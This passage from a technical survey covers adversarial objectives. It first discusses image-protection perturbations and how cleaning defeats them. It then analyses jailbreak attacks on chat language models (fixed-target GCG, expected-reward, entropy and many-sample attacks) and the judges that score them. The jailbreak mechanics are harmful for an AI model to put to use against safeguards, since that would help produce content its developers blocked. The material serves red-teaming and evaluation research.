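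*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvDM, an untargeted attack that tries to minimise $p_\theta(x+\delta)$, the probability the model assigns to the perturbed picture. This probability can't be computed directly, so AdvDM repeatedly draws random noise and changes the picture to raise the denoising loss. The limit on the perturbation prevents the runaway growth that defeated the untargeted attack on VAEs.

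The substitution has a weakness. The training loss of a diffusion model is an upper bound on the quantity that AdvDM wants to raise:

$$-\log p_\theta(x)\le L_{\text{DM}}(x).$$

Raising an upper bound on a quantity does not guarantee that the quantity itself rises. Houdini, the surrogate for speech and pose models, is safer for an attacker to raise because it is normally a lower bound on the loss the attacker wants to increase. Even if the probability falls, a forger may still be able to learn the artist's style from the picture.

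*Glaze* (2023) describes a tool made to protect style alone. Its designers argue that moving the whole encoding wastes the perturbation on objects and positions that an artist does not need to hide. The difficulty is that style has no mathematical definition. Glaze gets round this by using a model to repaint the picture in a clearly different style $T$, which gives an image $\Omega(x,T)$ with the same content. It then minimises

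$$\|\Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2+\alpha\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\ 0\big),$$

where $\Phi$ extracts the features that the image model uses, and LPIPS is a learned measure of how visible the change is. The content of the two images is nearly the same, so most of the difference that the perturbation can remove is a difference of style.

| Goal | What the perturbation does | Main weakness |
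|---|---|---|
| Move the encoding (PhotoGuard) | Makes the picture look like a grey image to the encoder | The model still follows the prompt |
| Force an output (PhotoGuard) | Makes the edit come out as a chosen image | Costly, and the owner does not know the prompt |
| Raise the denoising loss (AdvDM) | Makes the picture look unlikely to the model | Does not specify what the output will show |
| Shift the style (Glaze) | Makes the model learn a different style | Leaves the content open to copying |

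Later methods combine or extend these goals. In *Mist*, Liang and Wu (2023) combined two of the losses and found that the result worked against more kinds of imitation. In *SPIN*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with the unknown prompt by maximising the difference from an unprotected edit, averaged over many points in the denoising process. They report that this also works better than earlier methods on prompts not used to make the perturbation.

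*MIRAGE* (2026) perturbs the picture so that a commercial editor's moderation system wrongly refuses to edit it. A refusal is much easier to recognise than a bad picture. The method also suits the strongest editors, which outsiders can use but not inspect.

### What counts as a spoiled picture

Suppose someone gives an image-editing model a protected photograph of a woman and asks it to put her in a prison cell, and the model produces a convincing cell with a stranger in it. This image is very different from what the model would have produced from the unprotected photograph, but it matches the prompt perfectly. The protection has worked for the woman, yet it would count as a failure under a measure based on the prompt.

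Salman and colleagues mainly measured how much edits of protected images differed from the same edits of unprotected images. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their 60 edits scored 0.75 when the perturbation was random noise, 0.58 after the encoder attack and 0.50 after the diffusion attack. The diffusion attack also made the edits match their prompts less closely.

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found that protecting a photograph often doesn't make edits match the prompt less closely. They protected about 8,000 photographs with PhotoGuard and edited them with Stable Diffusion. Depending on the prompt and the scoring method, 54% to 68% of the edits matched the prompt at least as well as edits of the unprotected photographs. They argue that the model treats the perturbation as noise and replaces it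 with new content from the prompt, so protection may help the person misusing the picture.

The scores do not fully support that conclusion. Some of the prompts were unrelated to the photograph. For example, one prompt was for two cats on a couch, while the original showed a girl at a cabin. An edit that matches such a prompt may contain nothing of the girl. One would also expect the encoder attack to produce a closer match to the prompt, because it removes information about the original and leaves the prompt to determine the result. Tang and colleagues also tested Glaze on direct edits, although its designers made it to disrupt fine-tuning.

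*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) criticises the usual comparison with an edit of the unprotected image because it does not measure whether the edit follows the prompt. The paper proposes a success rate based on how models that read both images and text judge the result.

In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) measure how much of the original face, object or artistic style remains after an edit, which is closer to what the picture's owner cares about. Editing removes some of the original even when a picture is unprotected, so they also made the same edits to unprotected copies. The table shows average similarity to the original, where 1 means no loss. SDST is another protection based on the diffusion process.

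| Protection | Before editing | After one edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.729 |
| Mist | 0.901 | 0.469 |
| SDST | 0.909 | 0.459 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.900 | 0.453 |
| AdvDM | 0.872 | 0.270 |

All four protections made the edited picture much less like the original. They also lowered the similarity score before anyone edited the picture, so a small part of the difference may come from their effect on the networks that measure similarity.

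Tang and Bharati then followed the pictures through four edits in a row. The protected pictures stayed less similar to the originals than the unprotected ones did. The study's ranking of the methods is much less useful, because it is based on a "survival ratio" in which a fall in similarity counts as lost protection, while in the single-edit results the same fall counts as success. Mist had the highest similarity of the four methods after one edit, so it ranks among the strongest at that point.

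### Whether the protection lasts

A forger can process a picture before using it. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that ordinary compression defeated PhotoGuard's encoder attack. After compression, the editing model kept the original subject and followed the prompt. Tang and Bharati report that protections survive compression, blurring and cropping, but in that test they compared the processed picture with the original and did not edit it afterwards. Their mixed sequences, in which edits follow such processing, are better evidence that some protection remains.

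For style, the most direct evidence comes from human judgments. *Glaze* asked artists to compare imitations with an artist's real work. With Stable Diffusion, over 93% of them rated the protection successful, compared with under 5% when the pictures had no protection. The artists could count an imitation as a failure because its style was wrong or because it was a bad picture.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) avoided defining style by showing people two imitations of the same artist, one made from protected pictures and one from unprotected pictures, and asking which was better. The protection has made no difference if people choose the imitation made from protected pictures half the time, and it works if they almost never choose it. The study covered ten artists, with ten prompts for each and five people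 judging each pair.

By this measure, Glaze's original results would correspond to a rate of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues found about 30% without trying to bypass the protection, probably because they fine-tuned the model with a slightly different program. When they added a little noise to the images and ran an ordinary upscaling tool before fine-tuning, the median rate rose above 40% for Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which is meant to prevent fake personal photographs. A forger who tried four methods and kept the best result did at least as well as one with unprotected pictures.

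The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part. A rate of 50% can also mean that both imitations were poor, as happened for some artists. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which resists the specific methods in the study but cannot protect pictures that artists have already published with an earlier version.

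This is the main disadvantage of using an attack as a defence. An ordinary attacker can study a finished model and needs to succeed only once. The owner of a picture has to act first, and the perturbation must work against every cleaning method $P$, editor $f$ and prompt $c$ that someone might use later. If $S$ measures how badly an edit is spoiled, the owner's real goal is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \min_{P,\,f,\,c}\ S\big(f(P(x+\delta),\,c)\big).$$

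The methods above optimise against one model or a few, usually with no cleaning step. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out that the person misusing the picture may clean it with one model and edit it with another, neither known to the owner. The choice of editing model matters even without cleaning. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) made perturbations using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on version 3, which uses a transformer. All the methods it tested, including its own, tended to do worse on version 3.

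Cleaning has also become easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, asked general-purpose image models to remove the noise. This defeated six protection schemes, including Mist and several watermarks, and did better than all four specialised removal methods they compared it with. Larger and newer models removed the noise better. They also built two protections that took their cleaning model into account, a step towards the max–min goal above, but the model still removed both.

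*BlurGuard* (2025) tested protections against seven cleaning methods and found that all the older ones failed easily, while its own held up and sometimes even improved after cleaning. But the designers of Mist and Glaze had also reported that their tools resisted cleaning, and Hönig and colleagues got past them with only small changes to the same techniques. *Fragile by Design* (2025) similarly found that two of the tools that protect faces from personalised image generation were strong until the researchers cleaned the pictures, and then failed completely.

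## Attacks on language models that write free text

A "jailbreak" is an input that gets a chat model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The exact wording of the response doesn't matter to the attacker, since thousands of different emails could, for example, serve as a convincing phishing email. Nobody has a formula for whether a paragraph would help someone commit a crime, just as nobody has one for the content of a picture.

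Let $x$ be the input, $y$ a response, and $F$ the event that the response has the forbidden property. The attacker wants to maximise

$$P(F\mid x)=\sum_y P(F\mid y)\,P(y\mid x).$$

The sum runs over every response the model could write, and there are too many to list. $P(F\mid y)$, the chance that a response $y$ has the property, is a judgement about meaning and has no gradient that an attacker could follow back to the input.

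### Aiming for one chosen opening

The usual way round this comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their attack leaves the user's request as it is and adds tokens to it. It then tries to make the model begin its response with one particular opening, which agrees to the request and restates it. If the opening has tokens $o_1,\dots,o_m$, the attacker minimises

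$$L(x)=-\log P(o\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(o_t\mid x,\,o_1,\dots,o_{t-1}).$$

He and Glass had used nearly the same fixed-target objective to search for inputs that produce whole hostile replies. In this attack, the objective covers only the first few words of the response and leaves the rest open. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its combined probability is 0.36 and the loss, which is the negative natural log of that probability, is 1.02.

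This loss is easy to compute because the attacker already knows the target text. One pass through the network gives the probability of every target token, without the model having to generate anything. The loss is the same cross-entropy used for classifiers, summed over the target positions. It also has a gradient with respect to the input. The attacker can't take a small step along that gradient because the input consists of whole tokens, but the gradient helps predict which token replacements are worth testing.

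Zou and colleagues considered using a complete forbidden answer as the target but saw two drawbacks. With this target, only one answer would count as correct, even though the model might be more likely to give another. It would also tie the attack to a single request, and they wanted additions that work on many.

Longer targets are also less likely to be produced in full. If an input gives every target token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token opening has a probability of 0.35, while a hundred-token answer has one of about 0.00003. But the attack succeeds whenever the model writes a complete target answer, so that answer's probability is a lower bound on $P(F\mid x)$. An opening gives no such bound. Zou and colleagues relied instead on the intuition that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to comply.

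An even shorter target, a single word of agreement, is less reliable. They point out that an input could make that word more likely by telling the model to ignore the request and tell a joke instead, so their opening also restates the request.

The method produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours on Vicuna, an open model. When the goal was a fixed piece of text, it produced 88 of 100 exact strings, compared with 25 for an earlier search method. Inputs developed on open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude.

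### When a likelier opening makes a weaker attack

The probability of success has two parts, one for responses that begin with the target opening and one for all the others:

$$P(F\mid x)=P(o\mid x)\,P(F\mid o,x)+\big(1-P(o\mid x)\big)\,P(F\mid \text{not } o,x).$$

The fixed-target objective raises $P(o\mid x)$ but leaves out the other two probabilities, which also depend on the input. The next example compares two inputs for the same request, using invented numbers.

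| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target opening | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Success among responses with that opening | 5% | 20% |
| Success among all other responses | 0% | 30% |
| Fixed-target loss (lower is better for the attacker) | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Total probability of success | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Input A succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03. Input B succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.29. An attacker who minimises the fixed-target loss chooses A over B, although B is almost ten times as likely to work. The objective is therefore not consistent in the sense used for classifiers, because a lower loss can mean a weaker attack.

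Something like input A occurs in practice. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues show an example in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). Their attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google, gave the target opening a probability of over 60%, but the model wrote the opening and then continued harmlessly. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which models repeat the agreeable opening and then refuse. According to the same paper, these generic openings are also improbable for models trained to refuse, so much of the search goes into forcing an unnatural phrase.

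An inconsistent objective can still be a useful guide. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four open models, all with the fixed-target loss. Methods that reached a lower loss tended to produce more harmful responses (rank correlation 0.90). But this correlation is between averages for whole methods, some of them very weak, so it doesn't rule out cases like A and B on individual requests.

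### Scoring the model's own responses

Geisler and colleagues replace the chosen opening with a score for whatever the model writes. If $R(y)$ is the reward, a number from 0 to 1 that a judge gives to response $y$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_x\ \mathbb E_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big].$$

This is the average reward over the model's possible responses to $x$, weighted by their probability. They usually see no need to limit the input, because the judge can check whether the response answers the original request. The same definition covers other failures, such as factual errors or revealing information that the model should have unlearned, if the judge scores those instead.

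Suppose the judge is calibrated, so that among responses it scores at 0.7, 70% really have the forbidden property. Then $R(y)=P(F\mid y)$, and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]=\sum_y P(F\mid y)\,P(y\mid x)=P(F\mid x),$$

which is exactly what the attacker wanted. It gives 0.03 for input A and 0.29 for input B, and so ranks them correctly. If the judge is not calibrated, the attacker maximises its average score instead, mistakes included.

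The fixed-target objective is a special case of maximising a judge's average score. If the judge gives 1 to every response that starts with the chosen opening $o$ and 0 to all others, its average score is $P(o\mid x)$. Minimising the fixed-target loss maximises the same probability, so the rest of the response doesn't affect the objective.

To optimise the average, the attacker needs its gradient, but the judge scores finished text and the model produces that text by picking discrete tokens. A standard identity from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, avoids the problem. Since $\nabla\log P=\nabla P/P$,

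$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E\big[R(y)\big]=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_x P(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_x\log P(y\mid x)\big].$$

The derivation assumes that the input affects the reward only through the response. This held in the experiments, where the judge saw the original request without the attacker's additions. The right-hand side requires no gradient through the judge. The attacker samples some responses, has the judge score them, and computes $\nabla_x\log P(y\mid x)$ for each, as a fixed-target attack does for its one target opening. Each sampled response becomes a temporary target, weighted according to its score.

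Geisler and colleagues also subtract the average score of the other samples from each sample's score, a standard way to make the estimate less noisy. If a harmful response scores 1 and two refusals score 0, their weights become 1, −½ and −½. The attack then makes the harmful response more likely and the refusals less likely.

If all three are refusals, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This is a serious problem at the start of an attack, when the model may comply only once in a thousand attempts and a few samples will almost never include a success. Biggio and colleagues encountered a similar flat region with neural networks. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant that moves the attack away from refusals even when every sample is a refusal. They also include the old fixed target among the samples, along with a harmful response if the attack has already produced one.

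These additions make the search practical, but the loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the average reward. It uses at most four responses, some deliberately chosen, and the set changes between steps. Geisler and colleagues concede that the loss they use is "not strictly consistent". The consistency argument applies to the ideal objective, which the attack only approximates.

### What the new objective gained

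They tested the objective on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own judge. They ran it with two search methods: GCG, which Zou and colleagues had introduced, and a version of PGD adapted to text. The table gives the share of requests for which the judge classified the model's response as harmful.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, expected reward | PGD, fixed target | PGD, expected reward |
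|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

They emphasise the rise from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. That rise is far too large to be chance with 200 requests, and the new objective did better in all ten comparisons. But the gain depends on the search method. With PGD, the fixed target reached 57% on the same model, and the new objective added only 12 points.

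The researchers ran each attack once per request and scored only the response from greedy decoding, so their figures don't measure $P(F\mid x)$, which the objective is meant to maximise. An input that produces harmful text 29% of the time could count as a complete success or a complete failure, depending on whether the greedy response is harmful.

The GCG attacks used the same judge for the reward and for the final evaluation, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that judge's errors. The PGD attacks used a different judge as a guide and still did better with the new objective, so exploiting the judge's errors is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

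The comparison also gave the new objective more computation. Both attacks took the same number of steps, but each step with the new objective had to generate and score responses. In one experiment, this meant a GCG step required 9.4 times as much computation on average. To account for this, Geisler and colleagues compared the attacks over the same running time on 50 requests. On Llama 3, the new objective still did better at most time limits.

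They also added the sampled responses to the fixed target one kind at a time. Adding a single randomly drawn response raised the success rate only from 35% to 36%. The rate rose to 56% when the loss included a harmful response that the model had already given, and to 73% when it also included the model's current most likely response. Much of the improvement seems to come from aiming at text that the model produces. This fits the policy-gradient identity and suggests that a simpler attack could improve a lot with a better choice of target.

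### Targets that change during the attack

Some attacks, such as *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, take that simpler route. In each round, *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* samples responses to the current input and picks one as the new target, scoring them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal. The target then stays the same until the next choice, as in an ordinary fixed-target attack.

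Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, start from the same goal as Geisler and colleagues, a high unsafe score from a judge whatever the wording, but they don't use the policy gradient. Their attack alternates between two problems. It first alters a numerical representation $r$ of the model's current response $y$ until the judge $S$ would call it unsafe:

$$\min_r\ -\log S(r)+\lambda\big(1-\cos(e(r),e(y))\big).$$

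Here $e$ turns a response into a vector that represents its meaning, and the second term keeps the altered response close to the model's current response. The attack then changes the input to minimise the squared difference between the model's logits and those of the altered response.

Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two problems in turn gives the best possible input. The proof treats text as continuous and assumes that the first step considers only responses that some permitted input can produce. In practice, the similarity term encourages this but does not guarantee it. An altered response may pass the judge even though no input would make the model write it, and the second step then cannot reach its target.

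Their attack still succeeded on an average of 96.8% of requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. On Llama 3 it reached 96.0%, 53 points more than the best rival that also had access to the model's weights. Every method compared stopped after a few steps, so the result is better evidence of speed than of what the slower attacks could eventually achieve. Geisler and colleagues had published a gradient-based attack with this kind of goal months before Huang and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first. Geisler and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Wichers and colleagues that computed gradients through both the model and a judge.

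### Classes of responses with the same meaning

Another way to loosen the target is to accept any response that means the same thing. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, define a class $\mathcal Y_\Phi$ of responses that comply with the request and share a meaning $\Phi$. The attacker maximises their combined probability:

$$\max_x \sum_{y\in\mathcal Y_\Phi}P(y\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(y\mid x)>\delta\ \text{ for every } y\in\mathcal Y_\Phi.$$

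Without the side condition, this is the expected reward under a judge that gives 1 to members of the class and 0 to everything else. If an input gives four equivalent answers a probability of 0.1 each, the class has a probability of 0.4, while a fixed-target attack on one of them would count only 0.1. At most $1/\delta$ responses can satisfy the side condition, because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A class with every possible paraphrase would therefore need an extremely small $\delta$.

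The attack doesn't compute this sum. Lian and colleagues argue that it is enough to maximise the probability of one representative response $y^*$, provided that the whole text, from the request to the response, stays below a limit on perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th token. It is 1 for a text that the model predicts with certainty, and 20 for one in which every token has a probability of 1/20. The idea is that a natural-sounding input which makes one harmful answer likely will also make its paraphrases likely, while a string of gibberish may produce only the exact words it was built for.

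In practice this is a fixed-target attack with a limit on how unnatural the text may be. The limit also helps against defences that reject inputs with high perplexity. The attack's success rate averaged 89.41% across 18 models and was 100% on 11 of them. An extended version in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) averaged 99.71% across 26 open models. Both averages measure a complete attack with its own search method, so they don't show how much of the success is due to the objective.

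The original idea is less suited to Llama 2 models, which concentrate their probability on very few responses and so leave little room for paraphrases. For these models, the extension by Lian and colleagues runs the search on another model with more varied outputs and then uses the resulting inputs on Llama 2.

### Counting the worst of many responses

Chat services answer huge numbers of requests, and a user who gets a refusal can simply ask again. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, therefore judge an attack by the most harmful of $n$ sampled responses. With a harm score $h$ from 0 to 1 and a threshold $\tau$, an attack succeeds if

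$$\max_{k=1,\dots,n} h(y_k)>\tau.$$

If each response succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ responses is $1-(1-p)^n$. Input A from the earlier example, with $p=0.03$, has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 responses. Input B, with $p=0.29$, has a 97% chance in ten.

For a single request, allowing $n$ samples instead of one doesn't change which input is better, because a higher chance of success per sample, $p$, gives a higher overall chance of success for every $n$. Across many requests, it can change which model looks safer. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of complying with each request every time it is sampled, while another always complies with 30% of requests and never with the rest. With one sample per request, the first model looks safer because it complies with 10% of requests on average, compared with 30% for the second.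 With 50 samples per request, the first model complies at least once with 99% of requests, while the second still complies with 30%.

Beyer and colleagues found that sampling more responses per request reversed which of two models appeared more robust. Under a GCG attack with a fixed target, one sample per request gave success rates of 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 samples, the rates were 87% and 79%. A developer who tested only one response per request would have wrongly concluded that Gemma was more robust.

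Sampling also takes little computation. One step of optimisation used as much computation as generating 35 to 392 additional responses, depending on the attack. By moving computation from optimisation to sampling, Beyer and colleagues raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, or matched the original results with as little as a hundredth of it. Even when they sent unaltered requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 50 times each, they got at least one harmful response for 46% of the requests.

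They then looked at how the responses changed during an attack. The scores fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant answers that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. Optimisation mainly reduced the number of refusals. Among the responses that were not refusals, the share of very harmful ones hardly changed.

This pattern would be expected with a fixed target, which rewards agreement and ignores what follows. But Beyer and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern with the expected-reward objective, which is supposed to reward harmful content, and they say the reason is unclear. The judge may be part of the reason. Geisler and colleagues report that their judge's scores were almost always close to 0 or 1, so making a weak answer slightly better added little to the reward.

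### Making the first word unpredictable

An attacker who can take many samples may not need to make harmful responses common. On a request that the model always refuses, raising $p$ from zero to 0.05 achieves almost nothing with one sample but gives a 92% chance of success with 50. Beyer and colleagues designed an objective for this situation that uses neither a target text nor a judge. It maximises the entropy of the first token,

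$$\max_x\ -\sum_{v\in S} q_v(x)\log q_v(x),$$

where $q_v(x)$ is the probability that the response begins with token $v$, and $S$ is a set of allowed tokens that leaves out control symbols. Entropy is highest when all the allowed tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model has only two possible first words: one with probability 0.98 that leads to a refusal, and one with probability 0.02 that leads to an answer. The entropy is 0.10. If the two words become equally likely, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the chance of an answer rises from 2% to 50%. If the answer then becomes more likely than the refusal, the entropy falls, so the objective works against the attacker. The objective is therefore inconsistent too, and it should do badly when the attacker gets only one sample.

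The results for GCG on 100 HarmBench requests mostly agree. The names of the last two models in the table indicate their special defences. "Circuit breakers" is training meant to disrupt the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful text, and "deeply aligned" means the model has learned to return to a refusal even after it has begun to comply.

| Model | Fixed target, 1 sample | Entropy, 1 sample | Fixed target, 50 samples | Entropy, 50 samples |
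|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

With 50 samples, neither objective is clearly better, and with 100 requests the differences of three to eight points could easily be due to chance. The main advantage of the entropy objective is speed. After a few steps of optimisation it reached 64% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 46% for the fixed target. Its harmful responses also sounded more natural, because the attack changes only how the model begins its response. When Beyer and colleagues applied the entropy objective to later tokens as well, it did no better and sometimes produced incoherent text.

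They were surprised that the entropy objective broke the deeply aligned model. They explain that the defence had taught the model to recover from one kind of agreeable opening, while the new objective produces many other kinds. But the fixed target did almost as well against this model with 50 sampled responses, so for this defence the number of responses mattered much more than the choice of objective.

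### A better loss or a better target

Choosing a better fixed target can also improve an attack without a new kind of objective. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) selects openings separately for each model, using two criteria. The model must often produce a harmful answer when it is given the opening and continues from there, and the opening must already be fairly likely. In the formula for $P(F\mid x)$, the first criterion raises $P(F\mid o,x)$ and the second makes a high $P(o\mid x)$ easier to reach. With these openings, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 14% to 80% on a strict test of whether the answer did what was requested.

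Geisler and colleagues combined these openings with their own objective, which allows a direct comparison on Llama 3 8B and a version with circuit breakers. Their baseline is higher than Zhu and colleagues' because they used a different test of success.

| Objective | Opening | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Standard | 35% | 2% |
| Fixed target | Chosen for the model | 70% | 14% |
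| Expected reward | Standard | 73% | 23% |
| Expected reward | Chosen for the model | 81% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a better opening raised success nearly as much as the new objective did, without the extra computation at every step. The new objective made more difference on the defended model, where it raised success from 14% to 48% even with a good opening. The paper's summary reports a gain from 2% to 50% against this defence, but the 50% was measured only on requests for which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded.

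In a controlled comparison from June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that changing the loss brought no consistent gain. Replacing the standard target with text from a copy of the model that no longer refuses multiplied the median success rate by more than 1.5. The losses they tried included the logit margin, which Carlini and Wagner had found very effective on image classifiers, and extra terms that act on the model's internal signals. None of them used a judge to score the model's own responses, so the result doesn't contradict Geisler and colleagues. The comparison used only one model, Gemma 3 12B, with 45 runs for each change. It measured how well an input worked on 100 other requests, and the changes that help most on those may differ from the ones that help most on the original request.

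It is therefore still unclear whether optimizing expected reward is worth the extra computation once the attacker has a good target. The table above suggests that it is, at least against a strong defence, but the expected-reward attacks used more computation, and the same judge provided the reward and decided whether the attack succeeded. These attacks also keep turning the model's own responses into targets, which makes the effect of the reward hard to separate from the effect of better targets. A fair test would give both objectives well-chosen openings and the same amount of computation, run them on several current models, and have a separate judge score many responses to each input.

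## Deciding whether free text meets the attacker's goal

The success rate of an attack on a chat model is the share of responses that a person or a program classified as harmful. Classification is often difficult because the model may refuse a forbidden request and then comply, agree and then ramble, or give useless instructions in a confident tone. Systematic mistakes in classifying these responses distort the success rate.

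### From refusal phrases to model judges

Early studies, including that of Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as a success if the response did not begin with a refusal phrase from a fixed list. The method needs little computation and is repeatable, but Mu's *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) calls it only a weak proxy for compliance, because a response can avoid an explicit refusal and still say nothing useful. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested it on random harmless paragraphs, and it wrongly classified 72% of them as successful attacks. They also found that success rates measured this way could change by up to 30% depending on how much text they let the model write.

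Human raters can judge what a response means, but they are slow and expensive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) spent their whole $2,500 budget on ratings for 1,361 responses. Human ratings don't settle every case either. Yong and colleagues reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translates the request into another language, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may also disagree about what is harmful.

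Most researchers now use a language model as the judge. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) describes this as standard practice and scores every response with a fixed version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Schwinn and colleagues warn that commercial judges may change over time, making old results impossible to compare with new ones. Using a fixed version avoids this problem.

### What HarmBench and StrongREJECT measure

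The HarmBench judge takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and classifies whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Responses that are vague, very short, or only discuss the behaviour don't count. A response with warnings still counts if the behaviour occurs. A clear attempt counts even if it fails, so a harmful program with bugs is a success for the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its general ability. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they compare the output with the original instead.

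The researchers trained the judge, a Llama 2 13B model, on verdicts from GPT-4. It matched human labels on 93.2% of about 600 responses, compared with 88.4% for an earlier judge based on GPT-4 and 69.9% for a check for refusal phrases. The 93.2% figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers had used the same labelled responses to refine their instructions for GPT-4.

StrongREJECT measures how much a response would help the attacker. Its judge decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

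$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A response rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores 0.5, the average of the rescaled ratings 0.75 and 0.25. A refusal scores 0. A harmful program that obviously doesn't work could therefore count as a success under HarmBench but score poorly here.

Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of the 1,361 responses, which came from four models and 17 attacks, and took the median. The table compares automatic methods with these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. "Bias" is the average amount by which a method scored higher than people did. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the attacks matched the human ranking for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, where 1 is a perfect match.

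| Method | Bias | Average error | Average error, harmful responses only | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| An earlier GPT-4 judge | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

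The moderation filter missed most of the harmful content, but its average error looks moderate because most of the responses were harmless. The earlier GPT-4 judge was about as accurate as the best methods on harmful responses, but did worse overall because it scored harmless ones too highly. HarmBench's result is the most reassuring in the table because other people collected the responses and wrote the rating instructions.

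The correlation of −0.39 for refusal phrases means this method tended to rank attacks higher when people ranked them lower. Souly and colleagues traced this to a side effect of the attacks. They applied the same attacks to a model without safety training, which would answer anyway, and to ordinary exam questions put to GPT-4o. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse. Checking only for refusals therefore tends to favour attacks that leave the model less able to help.

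### When most reported successes are false

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and 5% succeed. The judge wrongly counts 10% of the failures as successes and misses 10% of the real successes. It therefore counts 45 of the 50 real successes and 95 of the 950 failures, 140 in all. The reported success rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and 68% of the reported successes are false.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge flags and $f$ the share of failures that it flags, the expected reported rate is

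$$r=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

The next table applies this to the same judge, with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
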